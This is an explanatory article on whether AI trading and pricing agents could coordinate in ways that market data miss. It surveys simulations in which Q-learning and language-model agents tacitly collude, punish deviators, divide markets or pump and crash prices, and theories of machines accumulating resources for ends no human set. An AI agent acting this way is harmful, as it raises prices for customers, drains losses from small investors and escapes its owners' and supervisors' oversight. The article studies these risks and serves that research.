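# Whether AI agents could form an economy that humans fail to notice in market data

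## What a hidden machine economy would be, and what market data records

A hidden machine economy is sustained exchange or coordination among software agents that people watching market data do not recognise as such. An agent is software that chooses and carries out market actions itself. It may be a trading algorithm that learned by trial and error, or a system that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to follow plain-language instructions and place orders or make payments. The possibility matters to financial supervisors because the figures they see most readily, prices and total volumes, do not identify the people or software behind each trade.

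Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, divides the automation of trading into three waves. In the first, electronic order books replaced the trading floor. In the second, firms competed on speed, and by the late 2000s high-frequency traders had taken over market making on most venues. In the third, now under way, software built on language models searches for goods, negotiates and pays with little or no human involvement. People noticed the first two waves, but the third is harder to follow because a learning agent can adopt a new strategy without anyone reprogramming it, and because some of its dealing takes place off exchanges, where no public price forms.

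### Where the idea comes from

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) is an early statement of the idea. Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program, each time because the change raises profit. An algorithm-run fund then owns the company, and the company's customers are now the trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every firm changed in this way, the economy would go on building mines, roads and factories that no person wanted. In the smallest version, one firm makes mining robots from steel and sells them for steel, while another uses the robots to produce steel and sells it for robots. The two firms can keep trading even if nobody else wants either product.

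Alexander doubted that such loops would form except by accident. The first firms have to sell to people and later firms sell to those firms, so every layer ultimately serves a human want. People also remain the shareholders of last resort, although Alexander marked that step as uncertain. This argument is vulnerable to drift. If a hundred layers separated a mine from a consumer, and each was slightly out of line with the one below, the hundredth could be far out of line with what people want. The post concludes that the future will probably not look like this. Its one real example is two bidding algorithms that accidentally pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. The absurd price made the loop easy to spot, but onlookers would have had no such cue if the two programs had been reacting to each other at ordinary prices.

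Gray, in *Vaniver's Shortform*, a comment on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes an economy as a dense web of agents who trade, within which people draw somewhat arbitrary borders. As Adam Smith argued, larger economies support finer specialisation, and this gives everyone in them a reason to stay connected, but friction works against it. If deals between AI systems were much easier to make than deals that involve a person, the AI-to-AI part could separate in practice while staying formally linked to the human economy. Of the older texts, this one comes closest to the problem of market data, because the formal accounts could look intact throughout.

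In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) turned the speculation into a list of research questions for economists. They ask which standard results about markets still hold when agents buy, sell and bargain. They also point out that agents don't yet have an equivalent of the registered identities that courts, tax offices and credit agencies can use for people and companies. A payment record can therefore name both account holders without showing that software made the decisions on both sides.

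### Four readings of the question

In the mildest sense, a hidden machine economy is machine trading for human owners that nobody labels as such. Official statistics already miss a good deal of AI activity in this sense. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives two reasons. Spending on AI is spread across dozens of industry categories, including cloud computing and software publishing, and most AI output counts as an intermediate good, an input that another firm uses up and that statisticians leave out when they add up final products. Korinek and McKelvey treated the American AI sector as a separate economy that trades with the human one. They estimated its "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, up from $42 billion in 2023 and similar to the revenues of US scheduled passenger airlines. The estimate rests on strong assumptions, such as an even split of computing power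 between developing models and running them, and it covers model development and AI services, not trade among agents. Korinek and McKelvey do not think the activity that official statistics miss is yet large enough to change headline GDP much.

A label would be enough for people to notice machine trading, whether it was a category in the accounts or a marker on each order that software placed. Statisticians have started on the accounts. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that the 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts introduces AI as a distinct asset, but that valuing it and tracking inputs bought across borders remain difficult.

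Tacit collusion, in which competitors hold back to raise their joint profit without any agreement or message, is more serious. The agents' owners may know nothing about it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading algorithms in a simulated market could sustain such profits "without agreement, communication, or intent". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, replied that collusion means having a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement is a contradiction. That is fair as a point about ordinary English, and competition law also targets agreements between people. Economists, however, use the word for a pattern of strategies, and they look at how rivals would respond if one competitor stopped holding back. High profits alone are therefore not enough to show tacit collusion. There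 must also be evidence that the rivals' response would leave that competitor worse off. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, but for real markets, Hadfield and Koh point to German petrol retailing after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

Agents may also trade with one another on their users' behalf without colluding. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency for agents, which the first later spends on a request its user cares about more. Both users may gain. The hotel would record one ordinary booking, and the side payment might not appear in any market statistic. To notice such a trade, an observer would have to see the payment and know that software made the decisions on both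 sides. This may have to happen after the fact, because Tomašev and colleagues expect that human oversight in real time will often be impossible. A related hypothesis is that general capability could first appear in groups of agents rather than in one system, which is another reason to keep records of these trades.

The last possibility, the one Alexander had in mind, is that agents accumulate resources for ends no human set. For now, this exists only in simulation and theory. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without any economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources and negotiated over access to opportunities. The experimenters imposed the need for energy, so the result is evidence that scarcity can lead agents to trade, but it provides little evidence about whether agents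 would escape their owners' control.

An earlier version of the chapter by Hadfield and Koh describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and market participants cannot perfectly tell them from sound ones. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, all activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. To notice such an economy early, someone would have to trace the chain of ownership to its end and find either no person or an owner who never asked for the money to be used that way.

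People might not recognize a machine economy even if it were large. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity explodes while humans lose control of it, and Alexander's automated firms would likewise produce every usual sign of growth. In both cases, the national accounts would record the activity, but people could fail to notice that it had stopped serving them.

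### What market data records

How much anyone could notice depends on how fine the data are. The main kinds, from coarsest to finest, are as follows.

| Kind of data | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts | Output, income and spending of whole industries and sectors | Everyone |
| Prices and volumes | Price and size of completed trades, without names | Everyone, sometimes for a fee or after a delay |
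| Quotes | Prices and quantities at which traders currently offer to buy or sell | Everyone on an open exchange; outsiders see nothing in a dark pool until it reports a trade |
| Order messages | Every order, change, cancellation and failed attempt, with its time | The exchange, and the supervisors and researchers it supplies |
| Account-level records | Each order or trade together with the account that sent it | Brokers and exchanges for their own business; regulators across venues |
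| Public ledgers | Each transfer on a blockchain, wallet by wallet | Everyone, but without the identity of whoever controls a wallet |

Aggregate data, as economists use the term, are prices and total volumes with no record of who traded. Aldridge recounts a study of the London Stock Exchange in which Aquilina and colleagues obtained the exchange's own message data, including failed orders. They found that fast traders frequently race one another to the same quote, that the races last microseconds, and that they account for a substantial share of trading volume. Ordinary trade data omit the losers' attempts, so someone using only those data would see the winner's trade but not the race. The races are a documented case of machines interacting in a way that aggregate data leave out, though the interaction is fierce competition.

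Account-level records show more because they let an investigator follow one participant over time. In 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring exchanges and other self-regulatory organizations to plan and build a Consolidated Audit Trail, which captures customer and order events and gives regulators access to them. But these records are organized by customer, so an account that a person trades by hand can look the same as one that an agent runs for that person, unless someone adds a label.

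Anyone can read every individual transfer on a public ledger, which no stock exchange offers. But one agent can hold many wallets, and the ledger may contain nothing that links them. When agents trade with each other off exchanges, a ledger may still be the only record outside the companies that run the agents.

Tacit collusion is also hard to identify because it depends on how traders would have responded if one of them had cheated. All six kinds of data record only what traders did, and when a cartel works well nobody cheats, so the data don't show that response. Finer data reduce this problem but do not remove it.

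### The Kyle market

Measuring how far traders are holding back requires knowing how they would behave if they competed, and nobody knows that exactly in real markets. Much of the research on learning traders therefore uses the model from *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), in which that behavior can be worked out on paper.

An asset has a true value v, measured from what everyone expected beforehand. Informed traders know something about the value that the price does not yet reflect; here they know v itself, and each chooses an order x, positive to buy and negative to sell. Noise traders send orders that do not depend on information about value, and their total, u, is random. Order flow is buy orders minus sell orders over a period. With two informed traders it is

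y = x₁ + x₂ + u.

A market maker, the dealer who takes the other side of whatever is left over, sees y and nothing else, and sets the price

p = λy.

The price impact, λ, is how far the price moves for each unit of order flow. An informed trader that buys x units at price p earns (v − p)x, where v is the asset's value.

The market maker sees only the total, y, so it cannot tell whether a large y means that informed traders are buying or that noise traders happen to be. Kyle says the noise provides "camouflage". The market maker sets the price equal to the best estimate of v given y and breaks even on average, so the informed traders' profit comes from the noise traders' losses. In Kyle's model, which has a single informed trader, if noise trading doubles, the informed trader doubles its orders and its profit, and the behaviour of the price does not change.

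Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use the version with two informed traders and work out what each would do under competition and in a cartel. Let v and u both have variance 1, and let each trader order β units per unit of value, so that x = βv. The expected profit of trader 1 is

β₁(1 − λ(β₁ + β₂)).

A trader who trades harder earns more on each period's information but moves the price against both traders. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither trader gains by changing only its own order. Setting the slope of each trader's profit to zero gives β = 1/(3λ). The market maker's matching λ is √2/3, or about 0.47, so each trader orders 0.71 per unit of value. The cartel benchmark is the pair of orders with the highest joint profit. At the same λ, the two traders order a total of 1/(2λ) per unit of value, or 0.53 each.

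Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than expected. Under competition, the two traders buy 1.41 between them, the price rises by 0.67 on average, and each earns about 0.24. In the cartel, they buy 1.06, the price rises by only 0.50 on average, and each earns about 0.27, exactly 9/8 of the competitive profit. The cartel's price also reflects on average only half of what the traders know, instead of two-thirds, which hurts anyone who relies on prices for information.

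The 9/8 ratio holds only while λ stays at its competitive value, as it does in Tran and Yu's experiments with language models. If the market maker recalculated λ to suit the cartel's behaviour, λ would rise slightly, to 0.50. Each cartel member's best order would then be 0.50, half the order of the lone informed trader in Kyle's model. The gain from colluding, already modest at 12.5 per cent over competition, would shrink to about 6 per cent.

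A trader in the cartel can still gain by cheating. With λ at its competitive value, a trader whose partner orders 0.53 earns the most in a single period, about 0.30, by ordering 0.80. The partner's profit drops to 0.20, less than what it would earn under competition. A cartel therefore lasts only with enforcement, which is a response by rivals that makes cheating unprofitable. The simplest kind is a permanent return to competitive trading. Tran and Yu calculate that this threat keeps two traders in the cartel if each values next period's profit at more than 53 per cent of the same profit today and can see when the other has cheated.

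*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) looks for a pattern of temporary punishment. After one agent deviates, its competitors bid more aggressively, prices and the deviator's market share fall, and then bids and prices gradually return to their earlier levels. The study adds two conditions. Deviating must be profitable in the short run, since otherwise there is nothing to deter, and the high profits must disappear when agents care only about the present.

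These conditions matter because traders can also produce the cartel's numbers in another way. Two agents that order 0.53 per unit of value out of habit, whatever the other does, earn cartel profits even though either could cheat without risk.

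## How learning traders come to hold back without communicating

Simulated traders that learn by trial and error have developed both restraint that rests on a threat and restraint that is only habit. No programmer told them to cooperate or gave them a way to exchange messages. Each trader only adjusted its orders based on its own past profits. Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple method from the late 1980s, because researchers can inspect the trained program and see what it would do in any situation.

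### Q-learning step by step

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. A state is a situation the agent can tell apart from others, such as "the last price was high", and an action might be an order of a certain size. Each cell holds a Q-value, the agent's estimate of the total profit that will follow if it takes that action in that state and then keeps choosing the actions with the highest Q-values.

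In every period the agent looks up its current state and picks an action. Usually it takes the one with the highest Q-value, but now and then it explores by picking at random. Exploration is frequent at first and fades over time. The agent then collects its profit, sees which state comes next, and changes the one cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × highest Q in the next state).

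The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the agent gives its latest experience, so a high α makes the agent forget old experience quickly. The discount factor, ρ, sets how much next period's profit counts compared with the same profit today.

Take a trader in the Kyle market with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95. The last price was normal, and in that state the table holds 5.30 for a cautious order and 5.40 for an aggressive one. The trader places the aggressive order and earns 0.30, a little more than the 0.27 that caution would have brought. But the price jumps, which puts the trader in the state "the last price was high". The best value there is only 4.70, because the other trader also orders aggressively after a high price. The aggressive order's new value is

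0.9 × 5.40 + 0.1 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 4.70) = 5.34.

One more round like this lowers the aggressive order's value to 5.28. That is now less than the cautious order's value, so the trader stops ordering aggressively after a normal price. The table reflects only that poor periods follow large orders, and nothing in the program represents a rival or a threat.

Every other cell stays the same. This makes Q-learning slow, and it also means an action the agent has stopped choosing keeps its last value, even if that value is wrong, until the agent tries the action again.

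### The pricing experiment of 2020

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning agents set prices for competing products. Earlier simulations had produced high prices, but this was the first to show clearly which strategies produced them. Each agent chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

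They measured success by the share of the possible gain from collusion that the agents achieved:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit at the competitive benchmark and π_M the profit at the cartel benchmark. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. Across the learning rates and exploration speeds they tried, Δ lay between 0.70 and 0.90.

To test whether the high profits were a mistake, Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained agents to cut its price for a single period. Both agents cut their prices in the next period, then gradually returned to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. The price war made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average. When the forced cut was small, both agents then went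 below the forced price, which is consistent with punishment but not with a simple drift back to their old prices.

Two further checks also suggest that the threat of punishment sustained the collusion. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than competitive profits. When the experimenters lowered the discount factor to 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16, of which the coarse price grid alone could account for about 0.12. Adding competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it, with Δ at 0.64 for three firms and 0.56 for four.

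The agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and what they learned was specific to their partner. When the experimenters paired trained agents with new opponents, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Calvano and colleagues noted that millions of interactions can take place within days or hours in financial markets. But they warned that their results do not carry over directly, because supply and demand work differently in those markets and single firms usually have less market power.

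### Traders that see only a price

Each agent in the pricing experiment could see exactly what its rival had charged. A trader on an exchange usually sees a price that noise traders have also moved, so it can't be sure whether a rival has cheated. Dou and colleagues used simulations to test whether traders still learn to collude under this uncertainty.

Their market is a repeated version of Kyle's with two informed traders and an added group of "information-insensitive" investors, who buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, whatever the news about the asset. This group represents small investors who trade on price charts and funds that hold contracts to expiry as a hedge. When setting the price, the market maker balances keeping its own position small against keeping the price close to the asset's value. The price moves by a nearly fixed amount per unit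 of order flow if the added group is large, and the market works much like Kyle's if the group is tiny. A new asset trades in each period and pays out at the end of it, like an option on its last day, so the traders learn their profit at once.

The informed traders are Q-learning agents that choose among 15 order sizes. Each observes the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price, but never the other trader's order. The market maker also learns by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. The experimenters again ran 1,000 sessions per setting, and stopped only when every informed trader's strategy had stayed the same for a million periods in all 1,000 sessions. That took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

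With little noise trading, the agents reached a Δ of about 0.75. A full cartel in such a market earns only an eighth more than competing traders do, so the agents' profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. With heavy noise trading and the same learning settings, Δ was about 0.7. Δ was lower at noise levels in between, and the high values at the two ends have different causes.

#### Price triggers when noise is low

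In the quiet market, the agents learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They placed cautious orders as long as the last price was close to the one cautious trading would produce, and aggressive orders when it was too far from that price.

In Dou and colleagues' explanation, the agents start out competing because aggressive orders do better on average while both agents explore at random. Competition produces extreme prices, and the agents learn that the state after an extreme price is worth little. An aggressive order in a normal state then loses value each time an agent uses it, because it leads to that poor state, as in the worked example above. Cautious orders keep the value they had at the end of exploration. Eventually the aggressive order's value falls below that of the cautious orders, both agents switch to caution, and the profits that follow reinforce the switch.

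The experimenters tested this in three ways. They forced one trader to place a larger order for one period. It gained and the other lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The experimenters also added unexpected orders from the noise traders. An extra order worth 0.25 per cent of an informed trader's order had no effect, while extra orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off roughly the same burst of aggressive trading, which was much weaker a period later. The agents therefore punish even when nobody has cheated, because they react to the price and cannot see what moved it. Finally, the experimenters stopped the agents from observing the last price, and Δ fell to zero. This is the strongest evidence of the three, because it shows that the profits depended on the agents' ability to react to that price.

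Price triggers fail when noise is high because cheating is hard to distinguish from ordinary price fluctuations. With many information-insensitive investors, one unit of order flow moves the price by about 0.002, so a typical draw of noise trading moves it by 0.0002 in the low-noise market and by 0.2 in the high-noise market. When the asset is worth 1 more than expected, a cartel member that cheats by its most profitable amount pushes the price up by 0.125, which is easy to detect in the low-noise market but not in the high-noise one.

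They also fail, at any level of noise, when few investors are information-insensitive. The informed traders must then keep their orders small, or the market maker will infer what they know. With small orders, the price is mostly noise, so the other informed trader can learn as little from it as the market maker can. Kyle's own market is one such case, so the low-noise result depends on having many investors who ignore the news.

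#### Abandoned orders when noise is high

The agents in the noisy market also held back, but when the experimenters forced one of them to place a larger order, the other carried on as before, even though it had just lost money.

Dou and colleagues attribute this restraint to an "over-pruning bias". Suppose an aggressive order is really worth 5.40 and a cautious one 5.30. If noise traders buy at the same time as the agent, the agent pays too much, and a few such trades can push its estimate of the aggressive order's value down to 5.20. The agent then switches to the cautious order and, once exploration has faded, never finds out that 5.20 was too low. Good luck has no lasting effect, because even if it pushes the estimate up to 5.60, the agent keeps using the aggressive order and ordinary results bring the estimate back to 5.40. Another run of bad luck can still make the agent drop the order.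 Larger orders lose more in an unlucky trade, so they are the ones agents abandon. The agents therefore behave as if they disliked risk, although nobody gave them that preference.

The paper calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". They respond differently to almost everything the experimenters varied:

| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
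| Where it arises | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Heavy noise, or few information-insensitive investors |
| After one trader places a larger order | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other trader does not react |
| More noise | Δ falls | Δ rises |
| Agents give more weight to future profit | Δ rises | Hardly any effect |
| Who pays, with many information-insensitive investors | Those investors | Those investors and noise traders |

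Dou and colleagues count both cases as collusion, because their definition requires only that traders earn profits above the competitive level and that a trader could gain at the others' expense by deviating. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of reward and punishment, which fits the idea of enforcement. By that stricter test, there is no collusion in the noisy market. Under either definition, the other side of the market loses money.

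### Liquidity and the information in prices

Dou and colleagues measure how much information prices carry by comparing the variance of the informed traders' orders with the variance of noise trading. If price impact is fixed, a full cartel orders three-quarters of the competitive amount, so the variance of its orders falls to nine-sixteenths of the competitive level and the measure drops by 44 per cent. Mispricing, the average gap between the price and the asset's value, grows by half because the price reflects less of what the traders know. The simulated traders held back less than a full cartel would, so their effect was somewhat smaller. Liquidity also falls, meaning that each unit of noise trading leaves the market maker with a larger position. When the experimenters raised the number of informed traders from two towards nine, mispricing shrank, prices became more informative and the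 market became more liquid.

In the quiet market, each informed trader earned about 54 per period and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. In the noisy market, the informed traders earned the same profit, but 20 of the 108 came from noise traders. With even more noise, the information-insensitive investors gained 16 and the noise traders lost 125. A supervisor could not have told these three markets apart from the informed traders' profits alone.

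### Pushing prices up and unwinding together

The agents described so far only react to the last price. Later work by the same group adds an explicit planning module that lets a trader work out how its orders today will change the market it faces later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

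The informed traders learn to exploit the feedback investors. They first buy heavily at the same time, which raises the price and draws the feedback investors in. Then they sell together to those investors at the inflated price, and the price collapses. The scheme also works in reverse, when the traders create a "negative bubble" by driving the price down and then buy back cheaply.

This is harder to sustain than steady restraint. Once a large bubble has formed, each trader gains most by selling first, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a trader who abandons the plan. According to Dou, the agents overcome both obstacles with "compounded price-trigger rules", again without communicating. The result is strongest when there is a lot of feedback trading.

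In slides for the European Central Bank, Goldstein compares this with the earlier finding. Traders that hold back make prices less informative, while traders that plan also make prices more volatile and expose the market to crashes. The second kind of coordination would show up in prices, but someone who saw a bubble and a crash would still need a reason to suspect coordination, since feedback investors can produce both on their own.

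### How market conditions change the result: electricity

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, an August 2026 study by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, simulates 18 versions of an electricity market. In each, four power generators on a seven-node network submit bids, and an operator picks the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. The study runs the market with and without limits on the lines, at three levels of demand, and with small, medium or large differences in the generators' costs. Its agents use neural networks instead of a table and train for 100,000 rounds, far fewer than in the trading experiments.

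Prices were only modestly above the competitive level when the transmission lines had no capacity limits. With limits they were much higher, and higher still when demand was high and costs were similar. But a generator behind a congested line can charge more without colluding, so the study tested three of the most suspicious cases for collusion. In the two with low demand, generators punished a deviation and later forgave it. In one of these, two generators did the punishing while a third hardly changed its bids, apparently because its help was not needed. In the medium-demand case, the generator that deviated kept its gain, and the study attributes the high prices to the network.

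One result complicates even the two positive cases. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou removed the agents' memory and almost all of their concern for the future, and the punishments disappeared but the bids did not fall consistently. They count this as support for collusion, since the agents had lost the means of enforcement. But it also means that enforcement was not needed to keep bids high, and that part of the mark-up came from congestion. The training method is another reason for caution, because while learning, though not while bidding, the agents used joint market information that real competitors would be unlikely to share.

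### Is it an artefact of slow or naive learning?

Several economists think that much of this is due more to Q-learning than to markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) sorts their criticisms. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that prices can look collusive because the agents explored too little. Banchio and Mantegazza attributed such prices to the learning rule itself. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes argue that the outcome depends on whether an agent also learns from the profits it would have made with other actions.

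*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the cleanest of these experiments, in which Asker's group used Q-learning agents that had no states and so could not punish each other. Prices were high when agents saw only their own profit. They became competitive when agents received full feedback, which let them update every action in each period. The high prices came from errors in the agents' estimates.

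In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the agents in that experiment explore mechanically, while their own explore at random, and that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The forced price cuts support this reply, because an estimation error does not produce a price war that ends after a few periods.

Dou and colleagues object that full feedback in trading requires a correct model of the market, which a program rarely has. This is true over the long run, but a firm with a decent estimate of price impact can work out roughly what a larger order would have earned in the same period. This is the information that an agent with an over-pruning bias lacks.

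Their own results also help to separate the two routes. When they made the agents forget very slowly (α = 0.001) and explore for longer, Δ was about 0.8 in the quiet market but only about 0.2 in the noisy one. Better learning left the price triggers intact and removed most of the over-pruning. At least in these simulations, the critics seem largely right about the noisy market but not about the quiet one.

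A second objection is that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusion. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined the algorithm's inner workings and found "no immediate reason for alarm". The version that *Management Science* published in June 2026 under the same title concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". It adds that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm.

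*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) illustrates the problem by comparing the million or so steps in the 2020 experiment with a market where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, a million steps would take 114 years. The trading experiments would also take decades, despite the speed of financial markets, because each of their periods ends with an asset paying out. With one payout a minute, day and night, 20 million periods would take 38 years.

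Calvano and colleagues gave two answers to this: their agents began to raise prices long before their behavior settled, and firms can train programs in a simulator before using them. The second answer matters more for trading, but Calvano and colleagues also found that most of the coordination disappears when an agent meets a new partner. The partners recovered quickly, though, so training in advance could shorten the process without completing it. Methods that learn faster than table-based ones would also help, and the electricity agents are an example, subject to the doubt about their training.

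A rival with a better program might also break the pattern. Siegieda (2026) cites den Boer and colleagues, who found that simpler algorithms can exploit Q-learning agents and make the outcome more competitive. The noisy trading market has the same weakness. When one trader forgot slowly (α = 0.001) and the other quickly (α = 0.1), the slower one reached a Δ of about 1.2, more than its share of a perfect cartel, and the faster one reached only 0.1, so any firm would prefer to be the slower one.

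Dou and colleagues reply that if one trader upgrades, the others will follow until nobody earns much. In an extended experiment, they let the agents learn which forgetting rate to use, and the agents settled on high rates, which kept their learning crude and their profits high. This answers the objection only for traders that choose from the same set of Q-learning programs. Profits above the competitive level would attract newcomers, and a newcomer with a different method has no stake in the arrangement.

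### Evidence from real financial markets

Nobody has yet documented learned collusion between trading algorithms in a real financial market. Goldstein writes in slides for the ECB that empirical analysis "is not readily available given data limitations", and proposes simulation instead. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (November 2026), a survey covering a wider class of agents, found that most evidence on herding, collusion and manipulation comes from simulated markets, and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live one.

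There are only weak hints that this happens in real markets. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but they cite no measurements. They also point to a study by Chen, Peng and Zhou, who found that AI-driven trading strategies profit mainly from small investors who trade on price charts. That fits the simulations, in which similar investors bear most of the losses. But competing algorithms would profit from the same investors, so the study does not show that any algorithms held back.

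The evidence from markets for goods is better. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices "substantial", citing German petrol stations and a study of repricing on Amazon that found patterns consistent with tacit collusion. But *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) calls direct evidence on algorithms and collusion "still scarce". Both can be right, because algorithms can also raise prices without collusion. For instance, Brown and MacKay found that all sellers' prices rise when only some of them adopt faster pricing software.

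*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* studies real electricity markets in which competing battery owners leave their bids to the same outside provider. It argues that such a provider turns common information into correlated bids. The owners' bids can then move together even if no agent has learned to punish another. Something similar could happen in finance, where AI trading systems often rely on similar underlying models, according to Dou and colleagues. The SEC has also approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

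## How agents built on language models behave in markets

An agent built on a language model doesn't need the slow training that is a drawback of Q-learning, because the provider has already trained the model on large collections of text. A firm can write a page of instructions and have the agent set prices or place orders the same day. Some of these agents already trade with real money, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. In May 2026, the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026). The evidence on how these agents affect one another again comes mostly from simulations.

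### One period in a simulated market

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced a design that several later pricing experiments copied. In each period, a program sends the model a text prompt containing the agent's goal, the cost of making one unit and a price above which no customer would buy. The prompt also lists the agent's own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and includes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote in the previous period. The model replies with its observations, new versions of both files and a price. The program then calculates sales and profits and starts the next period.

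The model doesn't change between periods, so anything the agent learns has to be in the prompt. When Fish and colleagues put one agent alone in a market, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased the two files after every period.

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language model has no table of values for researchers to inspect. It also picks at random among likely answers, so the same prompt can produce different prices. Researchers therefore have to test the agent in a situation many times to learn how it would respond. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* adds that providers update their models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one that is trading. The agent's written plans are easier to read than a table, but they can give the wrong reasons for its actions.

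### How wording changes prices

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Both agents were told to maximise long-run profit. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their rival was software. The researchers tested two prompts, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. One prompt ended with a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other with a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

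With both prompts, prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, whereas Q-learning agents had needed hundreds of thousands. Prices averaged 1.69 with the reminder. They were higher with the warning, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. The reminder gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the warning whether undercutting a competitor sells more, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. Neither sentence mentions collusion, so a firm could unknowingly pick the wording that is worse for its customers.

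The same thing happened in auctions where two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. Each agent kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value as profit when told in its prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when told that higher bids win more often.

Fish and colleagues tested whether the written plans affected prices. They restarted the pricing runs from an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The agent then set a price 0.039 higher on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. The plans therefore affect prices, and planning to avoid price wars is one reason the prices are high, but the effect is small.

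Evidence of enforcement is weaker. With the warning, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. With the reminder, the response was a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but it would also happen if sellers loosely followed each other's prices. When other experimenters forced one agent to cheat, most prompted models did not punish it.

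### Dividing products between sellers

Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha, Cai and Chen tested this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms that chose how much of two products to make, and each firm could make a different one more cheaply. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Some specialisation is normal under competition because the cheaper producer sells more, but it becomes suspicious when a firm gives up a product it could still sell at a profit.

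Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Institutional AI* (2026) with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running 90 sessions under each set of rules. An outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but forbidding collusion in the prompt did not.

### Messages, oversight and pressure

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used a market that works more like an exchange. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the price of each trade halfway between the two.

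In ten sessions, GPT-4.1 sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten they could not. With messages, their asking prices moved closer together over time, and the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. But the sellers made fewer trades, and their total profit was lower ($451 compared with $613), though the difference in profit could be due to chance.

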